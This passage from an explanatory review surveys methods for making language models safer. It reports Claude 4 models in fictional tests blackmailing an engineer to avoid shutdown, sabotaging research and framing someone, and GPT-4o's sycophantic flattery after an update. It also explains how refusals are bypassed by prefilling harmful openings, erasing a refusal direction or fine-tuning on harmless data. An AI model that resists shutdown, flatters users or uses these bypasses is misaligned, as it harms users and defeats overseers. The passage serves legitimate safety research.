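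The researchers allowed a failure rate of 10% and repeated the procedure 30 times with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B. None of the resulting models was unsafe. By the exact binomial bound, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, so 30 trials were just enough to show that it was within the limit. But all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

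They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has a limit on harm but no final test. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model once with each method at each of five limits. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest limits and HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF's less harmful on 46, Safe RLHF's on 29 and neither on 25.

The limit applies to average predicted harm, and harmless answers get negative scores, so a model could pass despite a few very dangerous answers if its other answers scored low enough. The zero point is also arbitrary. The cost model learns only from differences between two answers, so adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a fail.

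### Regulating a policy that already exists

Sometimes the owner already has a promising new policy and doesn't know whether it is safe. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, regulate such a policy with the help of a reference policy whose risk the owner accepts, such as an earlier release. They cap the probability of each action:

π_β(a | s) ∝ min(π_new(a | s), β × π_ref(a | s))

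The symbol ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a robot's reference policy takes the shortcut, the safe route and waiting with probabilities 0.01, 0.74 and 0.25, while a faster, untested policy uses 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01. If β is 2, the cap cuts the shortcut to 0.02 and leaves the other two unchanged. After rescaling, the robot takes the shortcut on 2.4% of visits instead of 20%. A very small β reproduces the reference policy, and a very large one reproduces the new policy.

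The method chooses β by starting near zero and increasing it. For each value, it estimates the risk by reweighting logged outcomes from earlier policies, the first of which was the reference policy, and adds an allowance that assumes the next case will turn out as badly as possible. It stops before the estimate exceeds the owner's tolerance. If it tried every value and kept the largest one that looked safe, it would tend to pick a value whose risk it had underestimated.

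The new policy needs no retraining. At run time, the software proposes actions and randomly rejects some of them at rates that produce the capped probabilities. This takes extra computation, and as with a shield, the protection disappears if someone runs the new policy without the rejection step.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that proposes sequences resembling those in protein design. Without regulation, the share of infeasible sequences, which break the task's rules, soon rose above 80%. With regulation, they could hold the share near a chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no regulation, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% tolerance would be far too high for collisions, so the experiment shows that the control works but not that it is practical at low risk.

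The guarantee allows a little more than the stated risk if replacing one record with another would change β a lot. It also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

### Keeping a safe policy safe during later training

Training a safe policy on a new task can make it unsafe. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) prevents this by limiting how far each weight can move. It first lists the states in which at least one action is unsafe, along with the safe actions in each. It then looks for the largest box around the current weights (a range for each weight) in which every combination of values gives a safe policy. After each training step, it clips any weight outside its range to the nearest value within it.

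To certify a box, a verifier calculates bounds on the network's outputs for all the weights in the box at once. It checks that the total probability of the safe actions always exceeds M/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. If M is 2, the threshold is 2/3, so at least one safe action must have a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3. The agent takes the most probable action, which is therefore safe.

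The researchers tested this in Frozen Lake, a grid world where an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They trained agents on one lake, retrained them on another with the holes in different places, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Training on the new lake | Dangerous states on the old lake with a safe choice | Safe runs on the old lake | Success on the new lake |
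|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Clipping to the certified box | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed the agent's choice for the worse in only 12% of the dangerous states, but that was enough to ruin nine out of ten runs. The box prevented this without reducing performance on the new lake, but performance dropped modestly on the largest grid tested.

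The certificate covers only the old lake, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid the holes in the new one. The method can only preserve safety, because it returns no box unless the starting policy passes the check. The owner of an unsafe robot would first have to repair it in some other way. The check also needs a finite list of states and an agent that always takes its most probable action, which rules out a chatbot that samples its words. Finally, the box has no effect on training unless the trainer chooses to use it.

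### Changed conditions, wrong labels and people who adapt

The statistical guarantees assume that the future resembles the data. Suppose a language model gives harmful answers to 20% of questions of one unusual kind, which make up 0.1% of the test prompts. Its overall rate of harmful answers is 0.02%, so it would probably answer 2,000 test prompts without giving a harmful answer. If these questions later make up 5% of traffic, the rate rises to 1%, well above the 0.15% bound, although the model hasn't changed. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating when they occur. SafeAdapt's certificate doesn't depend on how often each state comes up, but it fails if the list of unsafe actions becomes outdated, for example when somebody moves the forklift lane.

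Wrong cost labels are harder to detect, because the test relies on them too. If inspectors overlook one violation in five at random, the bound from a clean record of 2,000 episodes rises only slightly, from 0.15% to about 0.19%. But if the robot has no sensor that registers a near miss behind it, the logs will contain none of those near misses, and the bound won't cover them. HC-RLHF has this weakness because the cost model used in training also scores the safety test. If that model scores a politely worded dangerous recipe as harmless, fine-tuning may encourage such answers and the test will pass them. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework can't prevent harms that the user never considered.

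People can also change their behavior in response to the policy. Warehouse workers who notice that a robot always stops for them may start walking in front of it, and the old logs don't show how well it handles that. An attacker can do more damage, because a limit on average harm doesn't limit the harm from the worst inputs. Someone who discovers the unusual kind of question in the example can ask only that kind, and will get a harmful answer one time in five. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection and that this can weaken their guarantee, but they leave the problem to future work.

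## How is a language model trained to be safer after release?

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data that shows or rewards safe behaviour. Unlike HC-RLHF, the usual methods don't end with a statistical test, so developers must judge the result with separate evaluations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. OpenAI first used supervised training on ideal answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and training made the highly rated ones more likely.

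### Copying safe answers

In supervised fine-tuning, people or another model write a good answer to each training prompt. Training then raises the probability of that answer, token by token, by reducing this loss:

loss = −Σ ln π(next token | prompt and answer so far)

Suppose the ideal response to a request for a poison recipe is a three-token refusal, and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. The loss is 1.61 + 0.11 + 0.05 = 1.77. Nearly all of it comes from the first token, because a model that has started to refuse will usually finish the refusal. Training can therefore greatly reduce the loss just by changing how the answer begins.

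Supervised training on a safer model's answers never shows the model a bad answer, so it gives no direct signal about what to avoid. Arif and colleagues saw this effect when they used supervised training on their prefix patch, the artificial tokens they put in front of every prompt. Afterwards, the patched model still favoured the safe answer in only about half of the test pairs, no better than chance.

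### Rewarding safe answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses bad answers as well as good ones. As in HC-RLHF, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Training then adjusts the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × D(π, π_old)

Here r(x, y) is the predicted reward for answer y to prompt x, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the result. Without the penalty, training would favor strange answers that the reward model overrates, much as an offline learner favors actions that its critic overrates.

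The best possible policy for this objective has an exact formula, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the old model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.6 and a refusal with probability 0.4, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of a refusal by e², or about 7.4, and the harmful answer's probability falls to 17%. If β is 0.1, it falls to about 1 in 15,000. Even perfect training on this objective never reduces it to zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive.

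### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) produces the same kind of policy without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula above expresses the reward in terms of the two policies:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

The standard model of human preferences assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ turns any number into a probability. The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. A developer can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, with this loss:

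loss = −ln σ(β × [log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer])

An answer's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. The two models are identical when training starts, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

Suppose that after some training the refusal has a log-ratio of +2 and the harmful answer −3. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely as before to give the refusal and one-twentieth as likely to give the harmful answer. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. Training continues to widen the gap, but each pair changes the model less as its margin grows.

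The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so −1 and −6 would give the same value. The model would then refuse less often than it did at the start, and some third answer would take up the freed probability. The loss does not ensure that this third answer is good. When Arif and colleagues trained their prefix with DPO alone, toxicity fell but the text became much less fluent. Supervised training alone kept the text fluent but left toxicity close to its original level. They got both benefits by using supervised training first and then DPO.

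*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and found that it matched or beat existing forms of RLHF with almost no tuning. The paper left open how DPO-trained models compare with models trained on an explicit reward when prompts are unfamiliar.

### Training on internal states

The methods so far evaluate only the text a model produces. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training also work on the internal states that lead to that text. The next section discusses what each of these two methods changes inside the model.

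Circuit breakers aim to disrupt the states behind a harmful answer, however the user worded the request. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the old model and runs the same texts through both versions. On harmful text, training pushes the new model's internal states h_new away from the old ones. On harmless text, it keeps them the same:

loss = a × max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful text + b × ‖h_new − h_old‖² on harmless text

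The weights a and b balance the two aims. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if a harmful text used to produce the state (3, 4) and now produces (4, −3), the cosine is 0, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Later layers then receive numbers unlike those they normally process, so the answer tends to become gibberish. A developer who wants a polite refusal instead has to train for that separately.

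Latent adversarial training prepares a model for interference with its internal states. An algorithm searches for the small change δ to those states that does most to stop the model refusing. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway:

minimise over the weights: the highest loss on the refusal that any δ of size at most ε can cause

Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above zero. A harmful request scores 2, but the algorithm can lower any score by up to ε, which is 3 in this example, so it can make the model comply. Training must then raise that request's score above 3 so that the model still refuses. A larger ε widens the safety margin but may also raise the scores of harmless requests on similar subjects, so developers mix in ordinary prompts with helpful answers.

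Both methods need access to the model's layers during training. Afterwards the model runs as before, with no extra component.

### A patch of fifty artificial tokens

Arif and colleagues' prefix patch, published in November 2025, trains only its 50 artificial tokens, using supervised training and DPO. A safer model supplies the preferred answers, and the unpatched model supplies the rejected ones. The vendor needs only the safer model's text, so it can use a hosted model whose weights are secret.

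The researchers filtered the pairs. For toxicity, they kept a pair only if the two answers' toxicity scores differed by more than 0.3 and the better answer scored no higher than 0.5. Otherwise the patch might have learned to prefer a toxic answer to a slightly more toxic one. Training used 1,079 examples and took about 1.7 hours of GPU time. The patch is a 4.7-megabyte file, while the smallest Llama 2 takes up 13 gigabytes.

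Patches for three types of harm were each tested on three models. The table shows six of the nine results. A prompt counts as toxic if at least one of five answers to it is toxic.

| Measure | Model | Original | Patched | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| Toxic prompts | Llama 3 8B | 85.8% | 23.3% | 17.5% |
| Toxic prompts | Aya 23 8B | 88.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
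| Sentences with gendered words | Vicuna 13B | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered | Mistral 7B | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered | Llama 3 8B | 68% | 0% | 0% |

The toxicity figures vary between experiments. When the patched Llama 3 generated 25 answers per prompt instead of five, it gave at least one toxic answer to 45.8% of prompts. For Llama 2 with a toxicity patch, the paper's results range from 5% to 43%, depending partly on which safer model supplied the training answers.

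The patch stopped Vicuna 13B from writing gendered words but left most of its underlying preference between male and female words in place. Arif and colleagues also measured how unevenly each model divided its next-token probability between male and female words, on a scale from 0 (evenly) to 1. The patch lowered Vicuna 13B's score only from 0.45 to 0.43, which corresponds to a split of roughly 71 to 29. The safer model, whose weights the researchers had fine-tuned against bias, scored 0.14.

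The patch also made some of the text formulaic. In two published examples, the smaller Vicuna had to continue a sentence about a friend, who likes grey in one and collecting in the other. With the patch, both continuations describe the friend as "very social and outgoing" and then go on in almost identical words.

The zeros for harmful requests come from 320 test requests, so the true rate could be as high as 0.9% at 95% confidence. A written instruction to be safe only cut Llama 3's rate to 28.1%. The patched models also resisted three kinds of jailbreak, though one attack had just five queries per target. The classifier LlamaGuard both helped choose the training pairs and judged the answers, so the patch may have picked up LlamaGuard's mistakes.

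More seriously, Arif and colleagues didn't count refusals of harmless requests in this test, so a model that refused everything would also have scored 0%. They relied instead on perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. It rose from about 2.2 to about 9 on all three models. The table gives each patched model the same perplexity as its safer counterpart to four decimal places. But the sample answers from patched Mistral and its counterpart differ in wording, so the matching figures may be a copying error.

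Two of the three models with toxicity patches lost little general ability, as measured by MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Llama 2's score fell from 45.7% to 45.1% and Llama 3's from 66.0% to 65.9%. Aya 23, whose toxicity fell most, dropped from 49.4% to 44.0% overall, and from 66% to 52% on computer security questions. All three models became less fluent. Llama 3's perplexity, which is higher when text is less fluent, rose from 8.2 to 13.9, compared with 9.3 for its safer counterpart.

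Developers can trade fluency for safety by changing β. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 halved Llama 2's average toxicity score, from about 0.24 to 0.12, but increased perplexity from 10.8 to 13.2. This is surprising because a larger β in the DPO formula penalizes departures from the old model more heavily. However, the formula describes the result of perfect training, and a short run with 50 tokens may stop well before that.

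Arif and colleagues also compared the prefix with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only small matrices added inside the model's layers. LoRA reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix, but it slowed the model by 24%, while the prefix slowed it by 2.5%.

### Fixing a second fault

After fixing one fault in a model, its owner will often find another. Arif and colleagues tried fixing several faults in sequence on Llama 2. They trained the same 50 tokens first to reduce toxicity, then to reduce gender bias, and finally to make the model refuse harmful requests. They mixed some of the earlier examples into each later stage so the model would keep what it had learned.

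The share of toxic prompts fell from 100% to 43% after the first stage, then rose to 58% after the second and 85% after the third. By then the model answered 94% of harmful requests safely, up from 10%, but it had lost most of the reduction in toxicity. Freezing each finished patch and adding new tokens for the next fault did no better, with 93% of prompts toxic at the end. Averaging the numbers in three separately trained patches left the model as toxic as the original, and it refused slightly fewer harmful requests.

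A developer who fixes one fault at a time therefore has to rerun the tests for all earlier faults. These experiments used a tiny patch with little capacity to hold several fixes, so full fine-tuning may cause less forgetting.

### Which training carries over to new situations?

Nobody can write training examples for every situation a model will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of safety training at Anthropic by how far their effects spread beyond the situations used in training. They started from a known failure in which Claude 4 models, acting as agents in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and the researchers concluded that it hadn't covered cases like these.

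The first attempt was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. The second attempt instead used data in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The rates below are averages over the three tests.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices | 30 million | 15% |
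| Similar dilemmas, good choices with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

All the examples in the second row show an AI making the right choice, yet they helped little. The researchers produced the better examples in the third row by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect human decisions. They removed those instructions before training. The new answers explained why the wrong choice was wrong, whereas the earlier ones had often just ignored it.

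The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, even though the model in those examples never acts as an agent. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits overall. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had that training.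 Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it removes a warning sign while much of the problem remains.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents instead of conversations, using texts about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories targeted the test scenarios, but a large set of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers suspect that a model can treat a test as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it as science fiction would. One result supports this: in one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

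The document method is harder to apply to a released model. The researchers used it on base models, which have finished pretraining but haven't yet learned to hold a conversation, so a developer would have to repeat the later stages of training. The benefit lasted through a round of reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that round were designed to make the model less harmful, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit would last through months of training on, say, programming.

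Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized Claude models, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. They also don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Lindsey, who is also at Anthropic, is less encouraging about the field as a whole. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because training on a few carefully built datasets can generalise well even if training on most datasets doesn't.

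Deleting bad examples from the training data is no more dependable. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini picked up in supervised training, including blackmail in the same kind of fictional test and confusion about the date. The traits came in large part from the teacher model that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. A developer who copies answers from a safer model, as Arif and colleagues did, may therefore also copy habits that no filter would detect.

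AI agents can now search for better training methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to fix ten kinds of failure, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one GPU and tried to improve its benchmark scores while preserving its general ability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

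### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Further training can also make a released model worse. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.75 to 0.63 if feedback makes up 10% of the total reward, but the flattering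 one wins by 0.72 to 0.60 if feedback makes up 40%.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The new instructions changed only the model's input and served as a stopgap until the slower, more complete fix was in place.

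Before release, OpenAI's own evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which had helped cause the problem in training. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

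Restoring the old weights completely undid the faulty training, which further fine-tuning could not have guaranteed. OpenAI could do this because it hosts the model and had an earlier version it considered acceptable. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

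## What changes inside a model that has learned to refuse?

Most studies of models' internals suggest that safety fine-tuning adds a thin layer of control over abilities that largely remain.

### The wrapper

Early evidence came from networks small enough to analyze in detail. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained such networks mostly to count the a's in a string of letters, then fine-tuned them to count the b's. Each fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one. The researchers call a small change like this, on top of an old ability, a wrapper.

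The networks' answers suggested that they had stopped counting a's. But a linear probe, the kind of simple formula that Anthropic uses in its harm filter, could still recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers. When the researchers removed just 5 to 15 neurons (single computing units), the networks counted a's well again and got worse at counting b's.

Retraining also revived the old skill, within 100 to 1,000 steps if the original training had included plenty of both letters. A comparison network that had started out counting b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's.

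Jain and colleagues then tested language models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. A control model had seen no twists in its original training. In one version of the test, both models started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 training steps, the fine-tuned model reached 56% and the control 31%. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of a sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories, and this gap could be chance. The fine-tuned model's training loss is better evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

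Fine-tuning doesn't always leave the old ability intact. In experiments, a higher learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, sometimes altered the computation behind that ability, though developers usually choose low rates.

### A direction for refusal

Researchers can treat a language model's internal state at any layer as a point in a space with many dimensions. Subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average state for harmful ones gives a direction in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one such direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When they erased it from a model's internal states, the model stopped refusing harmful requests and its other abilities barely changed. When they added it, the model refused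 even harmless requests.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, and cone-shaped regions in which every direction controls it. They also showed that the direction found by the 2024 method affects more than refusal. Erasing it lowered seven models' scores on a truthfulness test by 3 to 8 points, while erasing their own direction lowered them by 2 to 4.

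Models also decline requests that are too vague or that they can't carry out. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly different. Adding any of the 11 directions made a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, in much the same proportions, but the wording of the refusals varied from citing a policy to asking for missing details. Erasing the safety direction largely stopped safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

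Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in the model's internal states. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while those states still marked the request as harmful.

### The first words of the answer

In the earlier example of a three-token refusal, nearly all the training loss came from the first token. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar bias in real safety training. On harmful answers, the chat models studied differed from their base models most in the first few tokens.

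A change to the opening can be enough to make a model look safe, because

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose training cuts the chance that the model begins a harmful answer from 80% to 0.1%, and leaves the chance that it completes an answer it has begun at 90%. The overall chance of a harmful answer falls from 72% to 0.09%. But if anything gets the model past the opening, it still completes the answer 90% of the time.

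Qi and colleagues tested both halves of this account on Llama 2. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of test requests. When the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The chat model normally refused almost all the requests, but when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time.

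One explanation for why refusal training mainly affects the start of a response is the training data. People who write example answers don't start to explain a burglary and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, which leaves nothing to penalise later in the response. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) add a compatible explanation. They argue that the training signal also weakens at later positions, because early tokens influence everything that follows.

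The account fits models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models instead fill in an answer over several passes and can choose a later word before an earlier one. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that fixing a refusal phrase in the first passes made such models safer wherever the phrase appeared, although it worked best at the start of the answer.

### What 100 harmless examples do

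If refusal depends on so little, training for an unrelated purpose might easily disturb it. Guo, Chen and colleagues examined how this happens in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). They used each model as released and made two safer versions of it, with 256 and about 10,000 extra safety examples. They then fine-tuned every version on 100 harmless examples, either adjusting all the weights or training only LoRA's small added matrices. The last column gives MMLU exam scores before and after full fine-tuning.

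| Model | Attack success before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6, 55.0 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5, 52.5 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1, 47.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 74.3, 69.7 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 74.0, 70.9 |
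| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 73.7, 68.7 |

The 85.7% figure is the worst case, and that model also lost about a fifth of its exam score. Qwen is a clearer example, because it lost only 4% to 7% of its score while attack success rose above 60%. The method of safety training made little difference. In a Llama model safety-trained with DPO, attack success rose from 0% to 67%.

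One existing explanation is that a few examples happen to move the weights directly against safety. Guo and colleagues therefore used two published ranking methods to pick the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. Attack success rates on the Llama models still reached 53% to 71%.

To locate the damage, they measured Fisher curvature, which describes how strongly a small change in the weights affects a particular output, in this case a refusal. For a small nudge in the most sensitive direction,

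change in behaviour ≈ ½ × sharpness × (size of nudge)²

After the harmless training, sharpness for refusals in part of the final layer was 11.2 times as high as before, so a nudge less than a third as large would have the same effect. Sharpness there was only 1.2 times as high for a science quiz, on which the researchers had trained a separate copy of the model.

These measurements came after refusal had broken down, so the sharpness may be a symptom of the breakdown. Sharpness here is based on the training signal for a refusal, which is tiny when a model is almost certain to refuse and grows as refusals become less likely. It should therefore rise in any model that has stopped refusing, but that doesn't explain why it rose in the last layers and fell in the middle ones.

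Guo and colleagues next passed the internal state after each layer through the model's own output stage to see which first word scored highest at that point. In the safe model, the score for refusal words overtook the score for compliant ones near the final layer. In the damaged model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

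A final experiment used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one model into another during the same request. It measured the margin for the first word of the response, which is the refusal score minus the compliance score. For example, if the damaged model has a margin of −4 and the safe one +6, a patch that raises the damaged model to +1 restores half the difference. Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the difference.

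That number is less impressive than it looks, because after the final layer the network only rescales the state and turns it into word scores. Copying that state therefore practically copies the first word. The weaker effect of patches in earlier layers is more informative, as it suggests that the later computation determines whether the model refuses or complies.

Ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless training mainly disrupts the link between recognising harm and refusing, and leaves the recognition intact.

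### What the surviving information proves

One of their arguments for this is weak. Starting Llama's answers with "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% without any training, and they reason that a fixed phrase can't add knowledge about safety, so the model must have kept that knowledge. But Qi and colleagues got an even larger drop from a base model that never had safety training. A model can learn from ordinary text in pretraining that a refusal usually follows an apology.

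The ten-example repair is better evidence, but it needs a comparison with a model that has nothing to recover. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) come closer to providing one in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained models to be safe, reversed the training until the safety score was back near its starting level, and then repeated the safety training. All the models started the last round with similar scores, but those with a longer first round relearned faster, so the earlier training had left a trace that wasn't visible in their behaviour.

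Huang and colleagues trained models to misbehave broadly, then corrected them with harmless data. A few steps of bad training brought the misbehaviour back. A corrected model's good behaviour is therefore not reliable evidence that the fault has gone.

The ease of breaking refusals and the ease of repairing them both suggest that information survives, but they don't show that the model has a usable harmful skill. A model can recognise a question about nerve agents because it has read thousands of news stories about them, without having learned the chemistry. If its refusals break, it may give a confident but useless answer that still counts as a successful attack. The fall in Llama's exam scores makes poor answers more likely.

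Jain and colleagues avoided this problem because their revived networks had to give the correct count. The equivalent test for a dangerous subject is to remove a model's refusals and then check what it knows, as evaluators do when they study what knowledge remains after unlearning.

### Making refusal reach further into the answer

Qi and colleagues tried to fix the shallow training by supplying the examples it lacked. They fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on 256 harmful requests, with answers that often begin harmfully and switch to a refusal after up to 100 tokens. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behaviour.

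| Test | Original | With the new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Jailbreak text found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

These are attack success rates on the same set of requests. General abilities hardly changed, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make the model unsafe.

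For companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model, the researchers designed a training loss that limits changes to the first five tokens of an answer. After training on 100 harmful examples, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 4.6% of the time with this loss and 88.9% without it. When customers' data consisted of maths problems, using the loss lowered Llama's score by about 4 points but did not lower Gemma's. Like SafeAdapt's box, the loss works only if whoever trains the model uses it.

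Others have tried to protect safety by blocking weight changes in the directions that matter most for it. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that safety has separate directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that blocking the sensitive directions at the start isn't enough, because training on a harmless task can avoid them at first and then curve into them. In its theory, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so training twice as long would do 16 times the damage.

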